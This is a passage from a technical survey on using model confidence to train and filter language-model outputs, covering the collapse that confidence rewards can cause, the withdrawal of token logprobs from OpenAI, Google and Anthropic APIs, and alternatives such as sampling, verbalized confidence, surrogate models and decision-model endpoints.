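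Ordinary training settings can also determine whether a model deteriorates and how quickly. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then deteriorated at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, but trained smoothly at $1 \times 10^{-6}$. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, models collapsed faster with 16 sampled answers per question than with 8. The reward keeps rising during such a collapse, so the developer needs some known correct answers to detect it.

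### Where confidence rewards still help

Defenders can reply that the method is still useful within its limits, for example if a developer stops early. Jin and colleagues trained on self-certainty for 50 steps and then on test results for 40, and reached 15.1% accuracy, about the same as training on test results from the start. The confidence phase added no accuracy, but it postponed the need for tests. Switching at step 105 was too late, and accuracy reached only 12.0%.

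On mathematics, one training pass with Intuitor followed by one that rewarded correct answers gave Qwen2.5-3B 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes that rewarded correct answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first pass made the model's reasoning more coherent, which made the second more effective. Adding the two rewards in a single run did not help.

Training on small, task-specific sets is the other promising use. He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of a competition test, using majority votes instead of correct answers. Accuracy improved on that test and on a different competition without collapsing. In a harsher experiment, they trained on 32 problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model became certain of the wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two other tests rose. It must have learned something more general than the answers, such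 as a better way of setting out its work.

This protection is weaker for programming. Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 problems of a LiveCodeBench test set. The decline came later than with the large training set, but the self-certainty reward still lowered accuracy on those problems from 16% to 10%.

Confidence rewards can work much better with a strong starting model. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with self-certainty as the reward, it reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% when trained on test results, and it kept its lead until the run ended at step 105. On a newer set of problems, the two rewards produced about the same score (26.3% and 26.5%). Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can avoid the collapse. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached 17.1% with the best confidence reward and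 22.1% with test results.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether averaging self-certainty over all tokens can sustain improvement. Its method ranks the certainty values within each answer, compares them with the values from other answers to the same question, and converts the comparisons into a yes-or-no reward. The paper reports better results than with earlier confidence rewards. But the reward still comes entirely from the model's own distributions, so a wrong answer generated with high certainty can earn it.

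## How API providers withdrew token probabilities, 2020 to 2026

Training on a model's own confidence requires control of the whole training process, so researchers have tried it mostly on open models. Filtering by confidence requires only a mean logprob, which anyone can compute from the token logprobs that some APIs return. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its provider's API, so they can get token probabilities only if the API returns them. OpenAI supplied them with GPT-3 in 2020. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3 models and Anthropic's Claude models all came without them.

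### OpenAI

The GPT-3 API, which opened in June 2020, could return logprobs for each generated token and a few alternatives, as well as for text the customer supplied. When OpenAI opened its first API for chat models in March 2023, it left logprobs out. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates their return to 15 December 2023. Five days later, OpenAI published a guide that recommended sorting news headlines automatically when logprobs indicated that the model was confident and sending the rest to a person.

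That access ended with reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. A developer wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that no reasoning model had returned logprobs since then. Another developer in the thread had used logprobs to judge how reliable answers were, but had to stop after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

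Accounts of whether the GPT-5 family returns logprobs conflict because access depends on the model and its settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return logprobs only with reasoning effort set to "none", which was the default for both, while the original GPT-5 models reject any request for them.

Even permitted requests sometimes failed. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of each generated token, but that all except GPT-5.1 returned a server error when asked for two or more alternative tokens. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error from GPT-5.4 mini. These errors were probably faults rather than policy, because when OpenAI refuses a logprob request, it normally returns a message that reasoning models do not support logprobs.

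OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with no logprobs and no way to turn reasoning off. Its guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers across the GPT-6 family to remove logprob settings unless reasoning effort is "none". Three of the cheaper models still accept "none", which implies they can return logprobs, although the guide does not confirm it.

| OpenAI model | Released | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|
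| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | May 2024, April 2025 | Yes |
| o1-preview and later o-series models | From September 2024 | No |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | No |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Yes, in developers' tests |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | December 2025, March 2026 | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | September and October 2026 | Apparently only with reasoning off |

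### Google

Google at first offered only an average logprob for the whole output. A developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* needed confidence scores for particular fields of a long structured answer, which an average cannot provide. Google then added token-level values to Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the developer hit a daily limit after three calls. Another developer found that requests for logprobs failed on several Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models.

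On 16 July 2025, Google engineer Dong (2025) announced full access to logprobs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Customers could get the logprob of each generated token and of 1 to 20 alternatives. Dong suggested accepting a classification only if its probability was above a threshold such as 90%, and asking a person to check it if the top two options were close in probability. Dong also suggested using the average logprob to measure how well a retrieved document supported an answer.

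Three months later, Gemini 2.5 models stopped returning logprobs through the Gemini API. Developers in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* dated the change to about 24 October and found no announcement. One of them still got logprobs through Vertex AI, a separate route to the same models.

Vertex AI later withdrew logprobs for newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned them until the day of the post. Another developer lost access on Gemini 2.5 as well, but this was probably temporary or partial, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was still returning logprobs when J_Kvt started *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum about 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash.

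J_Kvt asked whether the loss of logprobs was a bug or deliberate, and whether they would come back. Someone, apparently on Google's staff, replied that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer returned logprobs, but gave no reason and did not say whether logprobs would return.

In 2025, Google's *Content generation parameters* explained how to request logprobs, but the 2026 Japanese edition of that page, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, has no entry for them. The November 2026 entries in Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe the features of three new models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Carbon and Neon, at length without mentioning logprobs. This omission is weaker evidence than an explicit refusal, but the entries give no sign that Google has restored logprobs.

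### Anthropic

Anthropic seems never to have offered logprobs. *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, its guide to using Claude with software written for OpenAI's API, currently lists both logprob settings as "Ignored" and the matching response field as "Always empty" for all models. The guide directs developers to Anthropic's own API for several other missing features, but not for logprobs.

Because Anthropic ignores the setting that requests token probabilities instead of returning an error, a program written for OpenAI's API will run normally on Claude but receive no probabilities. A filter that treats an empty field as zero would then rate every answer as completely certain, because a logprob of 0 means a probability of 1.

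### What outsiders learned from API probabilities

One possible reason to withhold probabilities is that they reveal something about the model itself. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$, by a matrix $W$ to get one logit per vocabulary token:

$$z = W h$$

A model's hidden size, $d$, may be only a few thousand while its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The logits can therefore vary in at most $d$ independent directions, and collecting enough logit vectors reveals $d$.

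Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover $W$, up to a change of coordinates, for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering that model's matrix would cost less than $2,000. The matrix is only the last layer, so recovering it is not enough to copy the model.

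In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size at about 4,096. They also showed that the directions in which the logits vary act as a signature of the model. They argued that this leak also benefits customers, who could use the signature to check which model an API is running and to detect unannounced changes.

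After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google restricted how API customers could combine logprobs with other settings, but left logprobs themselves available. OpenAI offered them on GPT-4o two months after the paper appeared, and Google launched them on Vertex AI 16 months after the paper. Concern about this kind of leak may have contributed to the later withdrawals, but it does not explain their timing.

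### Stated and inferred reasons

The providers have said very little about why they withhold logprobs. OpenAI's guides and error messages state the restriction without giving a reason. Google came closest to an explanation when LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, asked why a newer Google interface had no logprob setting. Google replied that it had simplified the interface to return a single best answer. This explains why the interface no longer offers several candidate answers, but not why it omits logprobs, which an API can return with a single answer.

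OpenAI allows logprobs only when reasoning is off, which suggests that reasoning is why it withholds them otherwise. The answer's token probabilities could reveal something about the hidden reasoning before them. They are also often close to 1 once the model has finished reasoning, so customers could easily misread them. OpenAI has not confirmed either explanation.

A common guess is that providers want to prevent distillation, meaning training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Token probabilities make distillation more efficient. If $p$ is the stronger model's distribution at one position and $q$ the distribution of the model in training, the loss is

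$$L = -\sum_v p(v)\ln q(v)$$

Without probabilities, the trainer sees only one sampled token $v$ and uses $-\ln q(v)$. This averages to $L$ over many samples, so training on text alone pushes the new model towards the same distribution but takes more data. If the stronger model gives the next token a probability of 0.7, one response with logprobs shows that number, while estimating it from sampled text to within about 0.05 takes more than 80 samples at that position.

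In practice, logprobs give distillation a smaller advantage, because an API lists at most 20 alternatives for each token and two models often divide text into different tokens, which prevents their probabilities from being matched directly. Withholding logprobs therefore makes distillation less efficient but does not prevent it.

Distillation became a diplomatic issue in 2026. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026).

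Any link between this dispute and the loss of logprobs is an inference. GPT-6 Astra launched without them five days before the accusation, but OpenAI had withheld them from reasoning models since 2024. Anyone who distilled a Claude model would have had to use its text output, because Anthropic's API returns no token probabilities.

### Which scores are lost

The table compares an API that returns no logprobs with one that returns them for the output and the top 20 alternatives at each position:

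| Score | No logprobs | Output logprobs and top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed or mean logprob, perplexity, lowest token probability | Lost | Available for the visible answer |
| Entropy | Lost | Approximate |
| Self-certainty over the whole vocabulary | Lost | Lost, but a top-20 version remains |
| P(True) | Lost | Available if "True" is among the listed tokens |
| Confidence along a hidden reasoning chain, as in DeepConf | Lost | Lost |
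| Probability of supplied text | Lost | Lost |
| Self-consistency | Available | Available |

OpenAI's chat API returns logprobs only for tokens that the model has just generated, so customers cannot directly get the probability of text they supply. Scoring an existing sentence requires the probability of each token given the ones before it, whether or not the model would have chosen that token. A customer could try to collect these probabilities one token at a time, but only if the API let them fix the beginning of the model's answer. Even then, the API would list no value for any token outside the top 20.

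The older interface that accepted raw text did not have this problem, but OpenAI's specification page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists that interface as unsupported. Toolformer's filter, the neutral-prompt correction for common wordings, and Agnimo and colleagues' scoring of old responses therefore cannot run on a model like this. Researchers also cannot use such a model's token probabilities to rate text that another model wrote.

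### What remains is incomplete

A developer who turns reasoning off to obtain logprobs gets a score for a different answer, produced without the model's usual reasoning. That score may still indicate how hard the question is, but it is weak evidence of whether the answer written after reasoning is correct. Developers can partly solve this by asking the model to reason in its answer. OpenAI recommends telling GPT-5.4 to outline its steps when reasoning is off, and the logprobs then cover those steps. When reasoning is hidden, customers may not even see the original text. For example, Anthropic's own API can return a summary of Claude's reasoning.

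Listing only the 20 most likely tokens affects entropy estimates most when the model is uncertain. Suppose those tokens hold 90% of the probability and the least likely of them has 0.5%. The unlisted tokens then add between 0.53 and 1.45 nats to the entropy, depending on how the other 10% is spread across the rest of a 200,000-token vocabulary. If the unlisted tokens hold only 0.1% of the probability, they add at most about 0.02 nats.

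Self-certainty over the whole vocabulary is affected more, because the top 20 tokens supply only one in 10,000 of its terms. The other terms could have almost any value, since an unlisted token's probability may be one in a million or one in a trillion. The top-20 version that Zhou and colleagues used would still work.

The returned numbers may also be rounded. At a temperature of 1, the difference between two logprobs at the same position equals the difference between their logits. In every example of alternatives in OpenAI's 2023 guide, these differences are multiples of 0.125, apart from tiny rounding errors. A step of 0.125 changes the ratio of two probabilities by about 13%. Rounding could explain why "is" and "My" had exactly the same probability in the television example, since it would have removed any smaller difference.

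The rounding may come from the low-precision number formats that models often run in, rather than from an attempt to hide the exact values. A developer in *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1* believes that the model samples from these same coarse values. The main effect on a filter is that some outputs get the same score.

The same developer believes that OpenAI removes special tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but the effect would be easy to calculate. If the removed tokens have a total probability of $f$, every other probability changes to

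$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{1-f}$$

Suppose the model gives 0.40 to ending its answer, 0.45 to "and" and 0.15 to "but". If a provider removed the option to end and rescaled the rest, "and" would appear to have a probability of 0.75. The score would be too high where the model was unsure whether to continue, and the summed logprob would no longer give the probability of the whole answer. Scores from that provider would not be comparable with scores from an open model.

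### Tuning a closed model or training another one

Losing logprobs affects two kinds of training that have very different rules. In the first, the provider tunes its own closed model on examples that a customer uploads. The customer never receives the weights, but can still do self-training by generating answers with that model, keeping the best and sending them back as training data.

Providers offer fine-tuning for some models. In October 2024, OpenAI launched a platform for tuning its cheaper models on the outputs of its stronger ones. It opened GPT-4.1 to supervised fine-tuning in April 2025 and added preference training with DPO that June. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists fine-tuning as unsupported. Google made tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. If the forum reply about 3.X models applies to Gemini 3.8 Flash, customers can train the model on its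 own answers but cannot use its logprobs to select those answers.

The second kind is distillation, in which the customer uses a closed model's outputs to train a separate model. Providers restrict this mainly by contract. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) forbid using outputs to develop models that compete with its products. They make exceptions for tuning OpenAI's own models through its service, and for models that mainly classify or organize data and that the customer does not distribute or sell. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid using its services to build a competing product, including training a competing model. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using the API to develop models that compete with it.

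These terms apply whether or not the API returns logprobs, and they leave some doubt about what counts as competing. A company that trains a small model to sort its own invoices is probably not competing with OpenAI, but one that trains a general assistant for sale probably is. Training an open model on its own outputs avoids the closed providers' terms and gives the developer access to every token probability, although the model's licence may set other limits.

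## Selecting data without token probabilities, 2022 to 2026

When a closed model withholds token probabilities, developers have to select its outputs using other evidence. They can draw more samples, ask the model how sure it is, have a second model rate the text, or run the answer to see whether it works. None of these recovers the mean logprob, but a filter needs evidence of correctness, which the mean logprob provides only indirectly.

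### Repeated sampling

A developer who sees only text can in principle estimate the probability of any output from the share of samples in which it appears, but whole answers are far too rare for this to work. The share approaches the true probability only as the number of samples grows. If the tokens of a 200-token answer have a geometric mean probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 in 10 billion. A developer would need about 1.4 billion samples to expect to see it once.

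Short final answers do recur, because many different solutions can end in the same number. Sampling can therefore estimate how often a model reaches a particular answer, which is the quantity behind self-consistency. If the true rate is $p$, the share observed in $n$ samples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true agreement rate is 0.8, an estimate from 16 samples has a standard error of 0.10, and halving that error takes 64 samples. A filter that keeps an answer only if at least 13 of 16 samples agree on it will pass an answer with a true rate of 0.9 93% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.6 about 7% of the time. Sixteen samples can separate those two answers, but they cannot reliably rank answers with rates of 0.75 and 0.85.

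The standard error reflects only the variation from random sampling. If a model makes the same mistake nearly every time, drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of how often it makes that mistake.

Sixteen samples also cost sixteen times as much as the single response that a logprob filter would score, and each sample from a reasoning model includes a full chain of reasoning. A developer can get more training data for the same money by keeping every solution that reaches the majority answer, as in PaLM's self-training. If 12 of the 16 agree, the developer gets 12 examples instead of one, though all 12 are for the same question.

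### Semantic entropy

Counting answers requires a program that can tell when two of them are the same. That is easy for numbers and harder for sentences. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, grouped sampled answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, according to a small model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The score is the entropy over groups instead of strings:

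$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $c$ runs over the groups and $s$ over the distinct answers in a group. This version sums the probabilities of the answers in each group, so it needs logprobs. A later version, discrete semantic entropy, replaces $p(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples that fall in the group, so it needs only the sampled text.

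Suppose that of ten sampled answers, four are "USA", three are "United States", two are "the US" and one is "Canada". The entropy is 1.28 if these count as four different answers. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. This removes the penalty that surface form competition puts on answers with several common wordings.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same two-way entailment test for factual questions and found that using plain string matching instead made no significant difference to their results. The answers in such tests are short, which probably leaves little room for rewording. Long answers, such as essays, seldom entail each other completely, so each may end up in its own group. Ten samples then get the maximum entropy of 2.30, regardless of their quality.

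Semantic entropy also gives only one value per question, so all ten samples above share the value 0.33, including "Canada". A training filter would have to use the entropy to choose questions and then keep only answers from the largest group.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Verbalized confidence takes much less compute, because the model only has to write a number after its answer. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues, which found that this number can be better calibrated than token probabilities in preference-tuned models. It also cites a 2024 paper by Xiong and colleagues, which found that models tend to overstate their confidence. Both findings can hold, because preference tuning can leave token probabilities even worse calibrated than an overconfident number.

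Newer models are still overconfident. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to pick the better of two responses and write a probability for each verdict. GPT-6 Astra gave a probability of at least 0.9 for between 25% and 41% of its wrong verdicts, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would have let those errors through.

How well the number ranks answers is a separate matter. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared verbalized confidence with self-consistency on 17 tasks, using GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They scored the majority answer to each question. With several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over the samples that gave that answer. They also combined the two signals:

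$$\text{combined} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share that agree}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average stated confidence})$$

The table gives the AUROC, averaged over models and tasks:

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Verbalized confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
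| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples with the combined score beat eight samples with either signal alone, partly because the share of two samples that agree can only be 0.5 or 1, so self-consistency leaves most questions tied. Stated confidence breaks the ties. If two samples agree with a stated confidence of 70%, the answer scores 0.85. If they disagree and the chosen one has a stated confidence of 95%, it scores about 0.73. Agreement counts for more than high stated confidence, but among questions where both samples agree, the more confident answers rank higher.

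With the same number of samples, self-consistency never outperformed verbalized confidence on average, but it did on some tasks. On law questions with eight samples, verbalized confidence scored 0.594 and self-consistency scored 0.668. On the 60 AIME competition problems with two samples, the scores were 0.672 and 0.826. Del and colleagues substantially improved verbalized confidence on AIME with a simpler prompt, so the prompt's wording also affects the results.

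These AUROCs compare answers to different questions, so they show how well a filter could choose which questions to train on but don't measure how well it could choose among several solutions to the same question. A developer should also delete the stated confidence number before training. Otherwise every selected example would end with a high number, and the model might learn to write one whatever its answer.

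### Predicting agreement from a single response

A developer with a large batch to filter can do the repeated sampling once, on a small set, and train a predictor to replace it. Zollo and colleagues propose a method of this kind, BASC, which needs no correct answers. It works as follows:

1. For each question in a small set, generate an answer and at least one independent second response, and record whether their final answers agree.
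2. Train a simple regression model to predict agreement from a numerical representation of the question and the first answer.
3. On separate questions, fit a step function that never decreases from the predictions to the observed rate of agreement. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.
4. From then on, score each new output from a single response.

A single comparison is a very noisy measure of how consistent one answer is, since it gives only 0 or 1. Pooling solves this. Let $S$ be the true chance that a second response agrees with an answer, $B$ the observed agreement, and $U$ the predictor's score. Then

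$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U]$$

If 200 answers have a score near 0.7 and 150 of their second responses agree, the average consistency in that group is about 0.75, with a standard error of 0.03. The developer doesn't learn the consistency of any single answer in the group, but can filter the data without it.

The main version uses the generator's internal values, which a closed model's owner withholds. A black-box variant computes the representation with Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model, and uses five responses per question to train the predictor. The experiments use 400 preparatory questions, half for each stage, for a total of 1,400 responses. That would add 1.4% to the number of generations for someone filtering 100,000 outputs.

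Zollo and colleagues tested BASC on nine open reasoning models and five tasks, and reported substantially better calibration with respect to correctness. The learned scores were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Step 3 alone could not have improved this separation, because it applies a function that never decreases, which cannot rank a lower-scoring output above a higher-scoring one.

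They prove that the calibration error shrinks as the calibration set grows, whatever the quality of the predictor. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Its bound falls roughly with the sixth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about 64 times as many. It also concerns agreement, while a filter needs correctness. With $Z$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and $C$ the final score,

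$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \;\le\; \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|$$

More unlabelled data shrinks the first term on the right but not the second, which is the gap between consistency and correctness. In self-training this gap is likely to grow, because each round makes the model more consistent, including in its mistakes. The developer would need to refit the predictor after each round, and even then it would miss the mistakes the model makes consistently.

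In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) train a logistic regression to predict directly whether a model's answer is correct. They put each question to the model in several altered forms and use numerical measures of how much the responses vary as features. In some cases this beat earlier black-box scores by more than ten points of AUROC, and a predictor fitted for one model also worked for others on the same dataset. The method needs several responses to each question and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

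### Borrowing another model's probabilities

When a closed model's API withholds token probabilities, an open model's own probabilities can be used instead. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) used them as confidence scores for answers from models such as GPT-4. Although the open model was often weaker, its probabilities ranked answers better than the closed model's verbalized confidence on 9 of 12 question-answering datasets. Combining the two scores gave the best results on all 12.

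This probably works because models find many of the same questions hard. Zhou and colleagues' results on reasoning models suggest that a confidence score mostly reflects the difficulty of the question, which a surrogate can estimate nearly as well as the generator. The surrogate should be much worse at telling apart two solutions from a stronger model. It may give an unusual but correct solution a low probability because it would not have written that solution itself.

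Scoring with the surrogate takes little compute because it reads the finished answer in one pass and generates no text. The greater danger for a filter is an error that both models share, because both will assign high probability to a false claim that is common in training text.

### Decision endpoints

In autumn 2026, a new type of service appeared that returns a probability, but only for a fixed question. The first was Jev, which the founder of the start-up TypeSafe AI announced on 14 September (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). A program sends Jev text or data, a question and the permitted answers, and gets back a probability for each answer. Jev generates no text. The question can ask for a yes or no, a choice among up to 255 options, or a level on a scale.

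Competitors followed within weeks. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) covers Microsoft's version, and Google, Perplexity and Cloudflare have released their own. OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available on 22 October. It runs on a version of GPT-6 Luna, one of the company's cheaper models (OpenAI, 2026, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*). OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens and TypeSafe charges 4.2 cents, and neither charges for output (Willison, 2026, *Release*).

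To filter training data, a developer would send a decision endpoint a question and the generator's answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. The resulting probability resembles P(True), except that P(True) comes from the model that wrote the answer, while the endpoint's probability comes from a separate judge of the finished text. GPT-6 Astra may have given two numbers similar probabilities before writing one of them, but the judge receives only the number Astra wrote. A developer therefore cannot use the judge's probability to replace the generator's own likelihood or to reconstruct the mean logprob.

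A separate judge can still be useful, because the flaw that produced a wrong answer may not affect the judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 cases in which Jev, a judge model, was confident but wrong according to the reference labels, and gave each case to three language models. They repeated Jev's answer in 242 of 252 verdicts. Either the four models make many of the same mistakes, or some of the reference labels were wrong. If the models make the same mistakes, a second judge would catch very few of the first one's confident errors.

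### Is the judge calibrated?

TypeSafe advertises calibrated probabilities and calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". It has not published the architecture, training data or reward, and its own evaluation compares Jev with the average answer of two leading language models rather than with known correct answers, as *Typed Decision Models* (2026) points out.

Independent tests disagree even about the direction of the error. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to generate support tickets, emails and other items whose correct labels follow from stated rules, so no item can have been in a training set. It tested Jev and five open models with the same kind of interface, and none was calibrated across questions. Jev was underconfident on every question in the main tests but overconfident on one of the additional tasks.

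Underconfidence can lead to bad decisions if a program takes the probabilities literally. In one test, missing a phishing email was 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the best policy was to flag any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 messages.

Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that Jev was overconfident. It chose among 77 possible intents for each message and was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1%. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Adjusting the temperature using 50 labelled messages lowered the typical calibration error on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059.

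Islam also summarizes two other tests. On police reports of road crashes in Texas, *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) found Jev underconfident, with a calibration slope of 1.63. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.63 would turn a stated 0.80 into about 0.91 if no other correction applied. The calibration error was already small, at 0.023, and recalibration reduced it to 0.007. In the other test, Jev was asked 400 times to predict the roll of a fair die. It chose 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19% of the time. A data filter would have no reason to ask this question, but the result shows that Jev can return a high probability without evidence to support it.

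Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no such service can be calibrated for every customer. Two companies that send the same email get the same probability, even if spam is common at one and rare at the other. The argument applies especially to self-training, where the share of correct answers varies by task and changes from round to round. Suppose a judge's score of 0.8 is accurate on a batch in which half the answers are correct. The starting odds are even, so the text of an answer with that score multiplies the odds by 4. On a harder batch where only 20% are correct, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4 makes them even, so an answer that scores 0.8 is right half the time.

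The practical remedy is to choose the threshold using labelled examples from the task itself. *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* (Levin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's guide also recommends this. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) describes a test in which six decision models had to find the logs containing an error among 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. OpenAI's model separated good logs from bad ones best. Several others did poorly at the default threshold of 0.50 but improved once the threshold was tuned on the data.

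### How well the judge ranks outputs

A filter that keeps the top half of answers depends only on how well confidence ranks them, and the results for ranking are better. Sharma and colleagues found that Jev's confidence ranked its own errors best, or equal best, on every question in their main tests. But the ranking is coarse. *Typed Decision Models* reports that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01, and 41% of its answers in Islam's test had a confidence of exactly 1.0. A filter keeping the top 20% would have had to pick at random from that group.

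Wording is a more serious problem. In a test by Sharma and colleagues, rephrasing the same rule changed Jev's accuracy on one question by up to 24 points. Rafe and Das cite a finding that a decision model can respond to an option's name and overlook its description. A developer may therefore select a different training set depending on whether the question asks if an answer is "correct", "valid" or "acceptable".

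Li and colleagues compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra and other judges on 5,172 judgments about model outputs, to measure where such a judge can replace a stronger one. Jev came within three points of GPT-6 Astra when the text contained everything needed for the verdict, for example when judging whether a supplied document supported an answer. It fell 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, programming, mathematics and logic, where the judge has to work out the answer. Those are the subjects in which language models have gained most from training on their own solutions.

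Jev's main attraction is its low price. Rating a million outputs would cost about $44 with Jev and $12,182 with GPT-6. Li and colleagues combined the two by accepting Jev's confident verdicts and sending the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of responses, the combination sent 31% to GPT-6, cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, and was 0.9 points more accurate. On two new, harder sets of problems, it sent 74% to GPT-6 and cost only a quarter less than GPT-6 alone.

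When building a training set, discarding doubtful outputs is cheaper than paying for a second opinion on them. Where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, its verdicts were right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6's were right 94.4% of the time. The remaining outputs will be those that are easy to judge, so the training set will lean towards simpler material. Filtering by confidence may also favour polished responses, because the AUROC of Jev's confidence for detecting its own errors fell from 0.84 to 0.76 when the wrong response was the more elaborately written one.

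None of these tests trained a generator on outputs that a decision endpoint had selected. The closest attempt is *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which uses Jev to rate how much a reinforcement learner can gain from each stored experience.

### Open weights and external checks

A developer can avoid the problem by generating the data with an open-weight model, which doesn't require special hardware. Sharma and colleagues queried two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-9B, through a service that passes requests to many hosts, and used only hosts that return logprobs. About 46,000 calls, each producing a single token, cost roughly $1. Hosts may return logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens, as they did here, so anyone who needs the full distribution still has to run the model themselves.

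An open model can also serve as the judge. In *Build your own decision model*, Tahir (2026) imitates a decision endpoint with Qwen3-1.7B by blocking every token except the permitted answer letters. Tahir warns that, without further training, the probabilities probably reflect which token is likely to come next, not whether the answer is correct. Models trained for the purpose do better, and Li and colleagues report that the best open decision models now match Jev's accuracy.

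Switching to an open model limits the training data to the quality of that model's best outputs. If a closed model solves problems that the open one cannot, even full access to the open model's probabilities will not supply the missing solutions.

External checks test the answer directly instead of using a confidence score. A program can run generated code against unit tests, compare a number with a known solution, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. These checks work without access to the model's confidence. Their results also mean the same thing when the model changes, which may be why rewards based on test results did not cause the collapse that confidence rewards did.

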